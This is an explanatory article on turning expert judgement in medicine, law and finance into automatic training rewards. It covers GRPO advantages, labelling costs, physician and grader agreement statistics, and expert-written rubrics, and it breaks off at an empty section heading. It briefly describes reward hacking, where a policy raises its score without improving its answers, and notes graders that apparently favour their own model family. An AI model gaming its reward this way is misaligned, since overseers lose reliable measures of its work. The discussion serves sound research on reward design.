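# Building an automatic reward from expert judgement in medicine, law and finance

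## What a verification function is, and why these three fields lack one

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming, partly because scoring answers in those fields takes almost no effort. A program compares the final number with the known result, or runs the code against a set of tests.

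Medicine, law and finance offer far fewer checks of this kind. It takes a doctor to judge whether a plan for a patient is safe, and someone who knows litigation to judge whether a brief is persuasive. These experts are expensive and slow, and they often disagree. Researchers have proposed several ways to use a limited amount of expert judgement to build a score that a computer can produce by itself, millions of times if needed. The proposals differ on what experts should supply, how to handle their disagreements, and how much error training can tolerate in the score.

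### The score, and what training does with it

A verification function takes a task and an answer and returns a score that can serve as a training reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on such scores, and its version is about as simple as they come. For a prompt x and an answer y:

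v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The Tulu team set α to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the known result. For prompts with explicit constraints on the output, a small program for each type of constraint tests whether the answer obeys it. Training maximises the average of v minus a penalty that grows as the policy (the model in training) drifts from the model it started as. Training on about 30,000 such prompts raised the team's 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.5 per cent both before and after.

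The definition allows partial credit as well as yes-or-no verdicts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) represents the verifier as a function that maps a prompt and an answer to a whole number between 0 and K. The score can come from a fixed rule or from a trained model that predicts it, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) discusses both kinds of reward. The definition also allows for wrong scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

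Many systems turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers to one problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, calculated by dividing by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the grader mistakenly accepts the second answer too, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are then +1, +1,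 −1 and −1, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one.

Only differences within the group count. A severe marker who takes twenty points off every answer produces the same advantages as a lenient one, provided the same marker scores the whole group. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out. Because the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a tiny inconsistency in the grading can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. This matters little when a program marks sums, but more when the reward is somebody's opinion on a scale. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division.

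### Three questions

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) mentions the use of RLVR on medical multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key. RLVR is harder to apply to the questions people bring to a professional. Here are three simplified examples.

A parent writes that a three-year-old weighing 14 kilograms has had a cough and a fever for two days, and asks how much paracetamol to give and whether the child should see a doctor. A program can check the dose. If the formulary allows 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram, a single dose has to fall between 140 and 210 milligrams, and a few lines of code can find the number in the answer and compare it with that range. A program can't check the referral advice the same way, because the right advice depends on how the child is breathing and drinking and on what the parent has left out. An answer can fail by sending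 everyone to hospital or by sending no one. Gold's CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes an emergency physician, Alice Chiao, who puts similar questions to models and steps in when an answer seems misleading, alarmist or "not quite safe", faults that a program can't look up in a table.

The legal question comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers assessed model-written work on 30 tasks. One type of task is to read an opponent's brief for summary judgment (a request that the court decide the case without a trial) and draft counter-arguments. A program can check that every cited case exists and that the quoted words appear in the opinion, but not how strong the arguments are. Yang and colleagues give good reasons not to use the result of the case as the answer key. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or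 the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side, so a score based on victories could reflect the case rather than the quality of the brief.

In finance, suppose an analyst values a company by assuming a cash flow of $100 million next year, growth of 3 per cent a year forever after that, and a discount rate of 9 per cent. The standard formula gives 100 / (0.09 − 0.03), or about $1.67 billion. With growth of 4 per cent, it gives $2 billion, a fifth more. A program can confirm both calculations, but the buyer and the seller will argue about which growth rate is reasonable for this company, and judging that takes someone who knows the industry.

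So each of these questions has a partial verification function, but a reward built from it alone would be poor. A reply with a perfect dose and reckless advice would get full marks. Once the policy gets the dose right every time, all the answers in a group score the same, so the advantage is zero and training stops before it can improve the parts of the answer that require judgement.

### What an expert can hand over

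An expert label is one expert's verdict on one answer, or on one point in it, such as whether a reply to the parent is safe. The label applies only to that answer, so when the policy writes a new reply, somebody has to judge that one too.

A reference answer is the reply that the expert would have written. It stays useful for longer, because a grader can compare any number of later answers with it. The comparison is the hard part, because two good replies to a worried parent, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. In mathematics, the comparison can be mechanical. For one evaluation, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) specifies a rule-based grader that extracts the boxed final answer, rounds it if necessary and tests whether it equals the known answer.

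A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a particular task. For the feverish child, one criterion might give five points for telling the parent which signs call for urgent care, and another might give three points for a dose within the range. Some rubrics also subtract points. Yang and colleagues used rubrics that legal experts had written for each task, and these deduct points for invented facts and irrelevant material.

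An automatic grader, also called a judge or a verifier, is a language model that scores another model's answer, usually using a rubric or a reference answer. The grader turns the expert's work into a full verification function because it can score answers that no expert has seen. Its scores may still differ from those the expert would have given.

### What the experts' time costs

Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, pays an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, and one listing offered up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on Mercor's advertisements, lists $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts.

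Rates vary much more across the market. PYMNTS, relaying Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally, shows rates for American roles in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 from $24 at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at the highest. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour. The supply of experts may also be a limit. Mercor's chief executive claims that the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as his company can supply, though he has an interest in saying so.

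Review time varies even more than pay. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues needed a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric, and 1.92 minutes to say which of two documents was better. The researchers note that some of that speed may come from shortcuts, such as preferring the longer document. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on real work from a range of occupations, experts took over an hour on average for each comparison, which included reading reference files and writing detailed justifications. Five minutes per answer is a modest estimate for professional work.

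For illustration, if a training set has 10,000 prompts and the policy writes 8 answers to each, experts must grade 80,000 answers. At 5 minutes per answer, a single pass through the prompts takes them about 6,700 hours, which costs about $670,000 at $100 an hour. If each answer took an hour, the cost would be $8 million. Eight answers per prompt is not many. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 for each of around 144,000 questions, or 9.2 million answers. Grading those would cost about $77 million at the same 5 minutes per answer and $100 an hour.

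The delay is arguably worse than the cost. Fifty experts working forty-hour weeks would need more than three weeks to grade the 80,000 answers. They also could not grade them all at once, because the policy changes after each batch and the updated policy writes the next one. A laboratory that wanted to repeat the run with a different setting would have to hire the experts again.

Experts can instead write rubrics and leave the scoring to a machine. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, planned an hour of physicians' time per case, half for writing the case and half for two reviewers. At that rate and $100 an hour, 10,000 prompts would cost $1 million. That is more than the $670,000 for one pass of direct grading, but the laboratory pays it only once and can reuse the rubrics, so they are cheaper from the second pass on.

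The scoring takes little time by comparison. The automatic grader in *JHealthBench-L* made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one graphics processor. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) collected 1,646 rubrics from 20 clinicians, with a median of five criteria each. At five criteria per answer and one judgement per criterion, the *JHealthBench-L* grader would need around 55 hours to score 80,000 answers. The two projects had different tasks and graders, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even so, the gap is large enough to explain why nearly everyone in this field wants an automatic grader.

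### From expert judgement to a reward

Most of the proposals follow the same steps. Researchers collect expert judgements, turn them into an automatic grader, and test the grader on expert labels that weren't used to build it. They then train the policy on the grader's scores and have experts check the result.

Shah and colleagues describe the early steps in detail, although they built their rubrics to evaluate a product, not to train a model. Their clinicians looked at three to five notes that an AI documentation tool had written about the same patient encounter, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. An automatic grader used the rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the worst note's highest score was below the best note's lowest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. This is a demanding test of whether the grader can apply the rubric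 as the clinician meant it, and nearly half the rubrics failed. But the clinician had both notes in view while writing, so a pass shows only that the rubric reproduces a choice the clinician had already made. It is weaker evidence that the rubric works on notes the clinician never saw, which are the only kind that a model being trained would produce.

*PRBench* (2025), a collection of law and finance tasks with expert rubrics, comes closer to the test on separate labels. Three candidate graders and two experts marked the same answers on 101 tasks, criterion by criterion. Two of the graders matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other, and *PRBench* adopted the cheaper one. Overall agreement like this can be high even if the grader does very badly on one criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, therefore argues for checking an automatic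 grader against physicians separately on each criterion.

The check after training is needed because training changes the answers that the grader has to score. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the current policy, and reports retraining its own as the policy changed. The policy can also find ways to raise its score without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. A grader that did well on earlier answers may do badly on answers that training has selected for high scores.

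The proposals differ in what the experts supply and how the grader uses it. In some, experts write the criteria for each task. In others, a language model writes the criteria to save the experts' time. Another approach learns the reward without written criteria, from answers that experts have written or from their choices between pairs of answers. Other proposals check the reasoning against rules, cited sources or what later happened in the case. Some keep experts involved throughout, but send them only the cases where the automatic grader's score is uncertain.

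## How far experts agree with one another, and automatic graders with experts

People usually decide whether an automatic grader is good enough to train on by comparing how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with one another. Two doctors might give the same verdict about three times in four, for example, and the grader might match a doctor about as often. Developers of medical, legal and financial benchmarks have all reported results of roughly this kind. But the grader can be treated as another expert only if it makes the sort of mistakes another expert would make, and an agreement rate can't show that.

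### Counting agreement

In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, physicians read models' answers to health questions and marked criteria as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 77 per cent of the verdicts were "met" and that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

Suppose two physicians mark the same 400 items, and each passes 308 and fails 92. They both pass 263 items and both fail 47. They disagree on the other 90, with each physician passing 45 that the other fails. Raw agreement is (263 + 47) / 400, or 77.5 per cent.

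Much of that agreement would arise by luck. If both physicians passed 77 per cent of items at random, they would still agree on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 64.6 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

The two physicians' agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect, which sounds much worse than 77.5 per cent.

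Macro-F1 scores each verdict separately and averages the two scores. The score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times they gave it between them. For "met" this is 2 × 263 / (308 + 308) = 0.85, and for "not met" it is 2 × 47 / (92 + 92) = 0.51. The average is 0.68. The physicians agree fairly well about what passes but poorly about what fails, a difference that the raw figure does not show.

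If a grader that passes every answer replaced one physician, its raw agreement with the other would be 77 per cent, half a percentage point below that of a real colleague. Its kappa would be 0 and its macro-F1 would be 0.44. It would be worthless as a reward, because every answer in a group would get the same score. Raw agreement is therefore a poor test of a grader whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

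Kappa can also mislead, because it depends heavily on the mix of items. In *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria, slightly less often than in HealthBench, yet kappa was 0.51. The final labels in the Japanese study were 48 per cent "met", so chance alone would produce agreement on only about half the items. This was a more even split than in HealthBench, so the Japanese physicians weren't necessarily more consistent.

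In the same project, two physicians reviewed each criterion of the draft rubrics and flagged any that needed fixing. They agreed 93.7 per cent of the time, but kappa was near zero. At least one of them flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria, and the published rates imply that they raised the same flag on at most about one. Nearly all their agreement was therefore on criteria that neither flagged. The researchers treat the 93.7 per cent as a sign that the criteria were in good shape by then, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability.

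### Where physicians disagree

An agreement rate also does not show why the experts differ. Some physicians may be harsher than others, some criteria may be vague, or some answers may be hard to judge. Each cause would call for a different remedy: replacing or recalibrating the physician, rewriting the criterion, or collecting more opinions on the answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to separate the causes of variation in HealthBench's data, which contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer to one prompt, judged on one of 34 criteria. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and used a statistical model to divide the variance of these labels by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8 per cent, leaving 81.8 per cent unexplained.

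The small physician share means that few doctors are consistently harsh or lenient. The fitted variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a doctor who is one standard deviation more lenient than average passes six or seven extra items in a hundred. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Removing the harsh physicians would therefore barely reduce disagreement in this dataset. Two doctors can still pass the same share of items but differ about which ones, so this doesn't show that physicians are interchangeable.

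Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8 per cent of the variation as two kinds of noise, following Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). "Pattern noise" is a physician's particular reaction to particular cases, and "occasion noise" is the variation that would appear if the same physician judged the same case on another day. However, the remainder can't all be noise, because their model has no term for the answer itself. Even if all the physicians agreed perfectly, good answers would pass and bad ones would fail, and the model would put that variation into the remainder.

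The remainder is 0.148 of the labels' total variance of 0.18, or 82 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that about a quarter of this remainder may be real difference between answers, on which the physicians agreed. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two raters differ, so a rate of 22.5 per cent gives about 0.11. Subtracting the small physician component leaves roughly 0.108 for disagreement about particular cases. That is still the largest component, at around 60 per cent of the total variance.

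Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the disagreements separately and found that the criterion explained between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of the variance, depending on the model and the measure. Knowing the criterion therefore hardly helps to predict whether two physicians will disagree, although it does help to predict whether an answer will pass. They conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement by much. That seems right for HealthBench's 34 criteria, which recur across thousands of cases. It is less clear for criteria that experts write for a single task, where bad wording might cause more disagreement.

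Several other methods of predicting when physicians would disagree had little success. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in their disagreement rates. Simple features such as the length of the answer gave an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random disputed case above a random undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. A laboratory therefore could not use these methods to send only the disputed cases to a second physician.

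Physicians' disagreement varied with the quality of the answer, which Borgohain and Mariathas measured by the share of physicians' verdicts that were passes. Physicians split on only 1.9 per cent of cases where that share was above 94 per cent, and on 38.5 per cent where it was below half. The fitted curve is an inverted U, with the most disagreement over answers of middling quality. Part of this is arithmetic, since an answer that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for a split. The pattern survived when the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, but it then explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. The evidence that disagreement falls is also weaker for bad answers than for good ones, because the lowest band covers everything below half and its disagreement rate is still high.

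Even a modest effect could cause problems in training. The answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so they may often be close in quality, but the reward has to separate them. If many of them are middling, the grader has to score the kind of answer on which physicians' own verdicts are least reliable.

The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group process among physicians had sorted some of HealthBench's prompts into three types. Some left out context or were ambiguously phrased, which Borgohain and Mariathas call reducible uncertainty. Others had all the necessary detail but raised a question on which medicine itself is unsettled. The rest involved no particular uncertainty. These are the disagreement rates over 8,526 cases:

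| Type of prompt | Physicians split on | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medically unsettled only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

Splits are about 2.1 times as frequent for prompts with missing context (28%) as for prompts without uncertainty (13.2%). The odds ratio is higher, at 2.55, because it compares the odds of a split, which are the share of splits divided by the share of agreements. These odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 for prompts with missing context and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 for prompts without uncertainty.

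When a parent asks about a child's fever without giving the child's age, each physician may imagine a different child and so judge the reply differently. The disagreement rate was also higher for prompts that physicians had marked, in another set of labels, as lacking enough context (35.3 per cent, against 25.8 per cent for prompts with enough). Writing fuller prompts may therefore be a simple way to get more consistent labels. Nobody has yet tested this directly by adding the missing facts to the same prompts and asking physicians to mark the answers again. The type of prompt also explains only 3.4 per cent of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain.

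The ratio of 1.01 for unsettled questions suggests that physicians can apply a rubric consistently even to a question that divides the profession, though the interval allows for odds up to a quarter higher. More importantly, the ratio is not evidence that the profession agrees on the question, because HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, not what they would do for the patient. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can agree that an answer mentions both, or that it admits the evidence is mixed.

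No physician in the HealthBench data marked the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion and how much would change if the same physicians marked the cases again. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) only 53 per cent of the time. If grading is similar, a fair part of the disagreement among experts comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. The automatic grader in *JHealthBench-L* also changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts when it marked the same answers on the same criteria a second time.

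### Graders beside experts

Because experts disagree this much, nobody can fairly expect a grader to match every one of them. It is more sensible to compare the grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another in the same study. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger comparisons of this kind, based on Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two groups of physicians separately marked 11 models' answers to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 verdicts per group. One group had 90 members, mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45, mostly attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The table shows their results alongside those of four other benchmarks.

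| Benchmark | What the experts judged | Measure | Expert with expert | Grader with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as reported by Borgohain and Mariathas | Criteria, health conversations | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| ClinConsensus, from Zheng and colleagues | Criteria, Chinese medical cases | Macro-F1 | 0.772 | 0.779 with residents' group, 0.738 with attendings' group (GPT-5.1) |
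| *JHealthBench-L* | Criteria, Japanese health consultations | Macro-F1 | 0.756 | 0.851 (best of nine), with adjudicated labels |
| *PRBench* | Criteria, law and finance questions | Kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) |
| *PRBench* | The same | Macro-F1 | 0.813 | 0.802 (GPT-4.1) |
| *GDPval* | Which of two pieces of work is better | Agreement, with half credit for near misses | 70.8% | 65.7% |

Figures can reasonably be compared across a row, with some exceptions, but not down a column. The 70.8 per cent in *GDPval*, for example, includes partial credit for ties, so it isn't a raw agreement rate. Each rater gives 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement on an item is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores. If one expert calls a tie and another prefers the model's work, their agreement is 0.5. A grader that called every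 comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50 per cent, whatever the experts preferred.

If guessing would produce roughly 50 per cent agreement, the experts in GDPval are about 21 points above guessing and the automatic grader about 16. The grader therefore achieves about three-quarters of the experts' agreement above guessing, a larger gap than the paper's description of "only 5 per cent below" implies. The agreement expected from guessing also depends on the models being tested. When a model's work is plainly worse, nearly everyone prefers the human's, so any two raters agree more often. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weaker models.

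Borgohain and Mariathas quote HealthBench's finding that physicians agreed with each other, and with the grader, between 55 and 75 per cent of the time. This can't be raw agreement, since physicians gave matching verdicts on 77.5 per cent of all cases and no theme had a disagreement rate above 30 per cent. The range is probably macro-F1 written as a percentage, and comparing it with another study's raw agreement would make it look as if HealthBench's physicians disagreed unusually often.

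In *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement was 0.016 higher by kappa and 0.011 lower by macro-F1, but with 101 tasks and no published intervals around these figures, the gaps are too small to establish a difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts less than GPT-4.1 did, with a kappa of only 0.535.

Agreement also depends on the answers being graded. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, physicians' agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 on answers from Kimi K2.5, although the cases and criteria were the same. The answers that were hard to grade were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid, and physicians differed on whether that was enough. An agreement figure measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold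 for another model's, or for the same model's after training.

The 0.851 in *JHealthBench-L* is not directly comparable with the physicians' 0.756, so it is a less clear win for automation than it seems, even though all nine graders scored above the physicians. The physicians' score compares one individual with another, while the graders' scores compare each grader with adjudicated labels, which a group including physicians settled after reviewing the disagreements. Adjudication removes individual mistakes, so these labels are easier to match.

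The study's appendix allows a fairer comparison. Against the adjudicated labels, the two sets of individual physician verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898, both above the best grader. This comparison favours the physicians, though, because their own verdicts went into the adjudication. In an indirect check on 52 of the cases that overlap with HealthBench's original English data, graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against individual physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. Both comparisons are imperfect, but the graders scored somewhat below the physicians in each.

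### Thinner evidence in law and finance

Researchers have long measured how much clinicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which pathologists reached 75.3 per cent concordance on breast biopsies overall and 48 per cent on atypia. In field trials of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for major depression was 0.28, even with structured criteria. Disagreement rates in radiology have stayed at about 30 to 40 per cent. These results concern diagnosis rather than grading a model's answers, but they make HealthBench's figures unsurprising.

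*PRBench* is the only one of the five benchmarks with its own agreement figures for law and finance. It pools the two fields, so the size of any gap between lawyers and financial analysts is unknown. Only two experts marked each answer, and the answers came from two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *PRBench* has no breakdown like the one for HealthBench, so the published figures don't show whether the disagreements come from strict individuals, loose criteria or difficult answers.

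The macro-F1 of 0.813 is higher than any medical figure for experts in the table of benchmarks, but that doesn't show that lawyers and analysts are more consistent than doctors. The project told its experts to write criteria on which most readers would agree. For example, lawyers who would disagree about whether to file at all can still agree on whether a memo mentions a filing deadline.

*PRBench* also reports that independent experts judged 93.9 per cent of the criteria valid. It gives no kappa for this figure, so the same doubt applies as to the 93.7 per cent in the Japanese study. Experts seldom objected to a criterion, but the figure doesn't show whether two experts would object to the same one. *GDPval* also includes legal and financial work, but its headline agreement figure is an average over 44 occupations.

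Some routine tasks in law and finance would suit the kind of expert-agreement study that has been done in medicine. Two lawyers can mark the same documents as relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit, and two underwriters can price the same risk. The results would need some interpretation before anyone could learn much about graders from them. Relevance is a single yes-or-no decision about a document, while a legal argument can be good in some respects and bad in others. An insurance premium is an amount of money, so agreement should be measured by the gap between the two quotes rather than by kappa.

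### Whether a matching grader can replace an expert

In a simple case, a grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another must be as good as they are. Suppose each criterion has a correct verdict, and each physician gets it right 88 per cent of the time, with mistakes that are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79 per cent of the time. If a grader's mistakes are also independent of theirs, and it agrees with a physician 79 per cent of the time, it must be right 88 per cent of the time too.

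The same example shows why scores against adjudicated labels look so high. If the adjudicated labels were perfect, a grader that matched 85 per cent of them would appear to beat the physicians' 79 per cent but would be less accurate than either physician.

This depends on the assumption about mistakes, which the results from Zheng and colleagues suggest is wrong. GPT-5.1 agreed with the residents' group about as well as the attendings' group did, with macro-F1 scores of 0.779 and 0.772 respectively. Yet it passed only 36.9 per cent of criteria, while the two groups of physicians passed 51.0 and 54.3 per cent. For an answer with 30 criteria, the grader would pass about 11 and the physicians 15 or 16.

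The pass rates and macro-F1 scores are enough to reconstruct roughly how the verdicts fell. Out of every 100 criteria:

| | GPT-5.1 and the residents' group | Attendings' group and the residents' group |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 33 | 41 |
| Both fail | 45 | 36 |
| Only the residents' group passes | 18 | 10 |
| Only the other rater passes | 4 | 13 |

Raw agreement is 78 per cent in one column and 77 in the other. The two groups of physicians differed in both directions, 13 against 10, but the grader failed something the physicians had passed more than four times as often as it passed something they had failed. For GPT-5.1 and the attendings' group, the ratio is about five to one. By the usual standard of agreement, the grader is comparable to another physician, but no physician group in the study was so skewed towards failing.

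Other models grade strictly too. In *JHealthBench-L*, all nine grader configurations, which used models from four developers, gave lower average scores than the adjudicated labels did. On a scale where meeting every positive criterion earns 1, the shortfall ranged from 0.046 for the grader that the researchers adopted to 0.219 for GPT-6.1-Sol. If the graders are all strict about the same things, a vote among them wouldn't remove the bias.

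How much a grader's strictness matters depends on the use. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly because it was strict, as they wanted a conservative estimate of what models can do. Rankings changed little when they used a second grader, trained on physicians' labels. The two graders shared four of their top five models, so a strict grader may be good enough for comparing models. Uniform strictness also does little harm in GRPO, which uses only the differences between rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt.

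The strictness is unlikely to be uniform, though. If the grader tends to fail points that an answer implies but doesn't state, an answer that spells out every item would beat a shorter one that a physician would consider just as good, in group after group. Few physicians in HealthBench were consistently harsh or lenient, so much of their individual error would average out with many of them sharing the marking. But a single automatic grader repeats its error across all 80,000 answers, and the policy can learn from it.

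A grader may also be biased towards particular answers. The grader in *GDPval*, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The average agreement of 65.7 per cent does not show this difference, which would be a serious problem for a laboratory that trains a model with a grader from the same family.

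Averages can also hide other weaknesses. Borgohain and Mariathas note that easy cases dominate HealthBench's overall score, and they suggest checking how graders perform on cases where physicians disagree. A grader could match physicians on all the obvious cases and still be close to useless on the disputed ones, which may be where the reward matters most.

A developer who wants to replace experts with a grader needs more than one agreement figure. They should start with a count of errors in each direction, which needs no new labels because it can be computed from those used to measure agreement. More labels would be needed to report results separately for each criterion, which *AI Consilium* calls for, and for each model that wrote the answers.

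An automatic grader can agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.844 against the residents' group and from 0.771 to 0.808 against the attendings' group, both above the 0.772 between the two groups. A grader that learns how physicians tend to judge can predict one physician's verdicts better than a colleague whose judgement has its own quirks. The test used answers from 11 models that had supplied no training data, but the training and test answers appear to come from the same 250 cases, with the same criteria. It is therefore still unclear how well such a grader would mark answers to new cases.

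## Turning experts' written criteria into a reward

A grader needs criteria for what matters in each new case. Experts can supply these by writing a rubric for the task.

Supporters of rubrics propose dividing the work between an expert, who writes the criteria, and a model, which checks replies against them. It takes a doctor to decide what a good reply to the parent of a feverish child must contain. Checking whether a reply names the signs that call for urgent care is much easier, and a cheap model may do it well even if it could never have written the list. The doctor writes the criteria once, and the model applies them to 80,000 replies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, argues that they suit fields with no verifiable reward because splitting quality into separate criteria makes it possible to check. The survey adds that rubrics also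 help in mathematics, where checking only the final answer would accept faulty reasoning that happened to reach it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as an extension of RLVR. Ordinary RLVR is then a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches the known result", and a weight of 1. A longer rubric can mix criteria that a program could check, such as the dose of paracetamol, with others that need judgement, such as the referral advice.

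When an answer scores 0.6 on a rubric, a developer can also see which criteria it failed. If the policy starts earning high scores with strange answers, the developer can find the criterion responsible and rewrite it. A common alternative, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, produces only a number. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

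### How experts wrote the criteria

HealthBench is the largest public example. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, nearly ten per conversation. Its agreement figures cover only the 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so they provide little evidence of agreement on the thousands written for a single conversation.

For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, or about six tasks and 106 criteria each. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients might ask, and in about 30 per cent of the tasks they developed the question over several turns with a chat model. For each task, they then wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for judging the final reply.

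The project required experts to write criteria that each tested one thing, had a true-or-false answer on which most readers would agree, and contained all the information needed to apply them. The criteria for a task also had to cover everything in a perfect answer without overlapping, so that an answer would not lose points twice for one mistake. For each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight within that level's range. The weights run from +10 to −10, excluding zero. A criterion with a negative weight describes something a good answer would not do, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the American tax code.

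A second expert in the same field reviewed and edited each task. An automated check compared the criteria with the rules, and reviewers read a random sample by hand. Finally, independent experts marked each criterion as justified or not, which produced the 93.9 per cent approval rate. These checks cover the criteria or the tasks, but none tests whether the answer with the highest total score is the one an expert would choose.

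A criterion can be easy to apply consistently without being the only reasonable view of a good answer, as one of the published finance tasks shows. The user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. An answer earns 10 points for correctly defining the ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30 days of net cash outflows under stress, and any two graders should agree on whether it does so. It earns another 10 for naming all four of these responses: adjusting the timing of payments, borrowing against collateral the same day, upgrading the collateral, and rotating or selling part of the portfolio. An answer that names three of the four gets the same score on this criterion as one that names none, which fits poorly with the rule that a criterion should test one thing. Another treasurer might also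 prefer a different list.

### From criteria to a number

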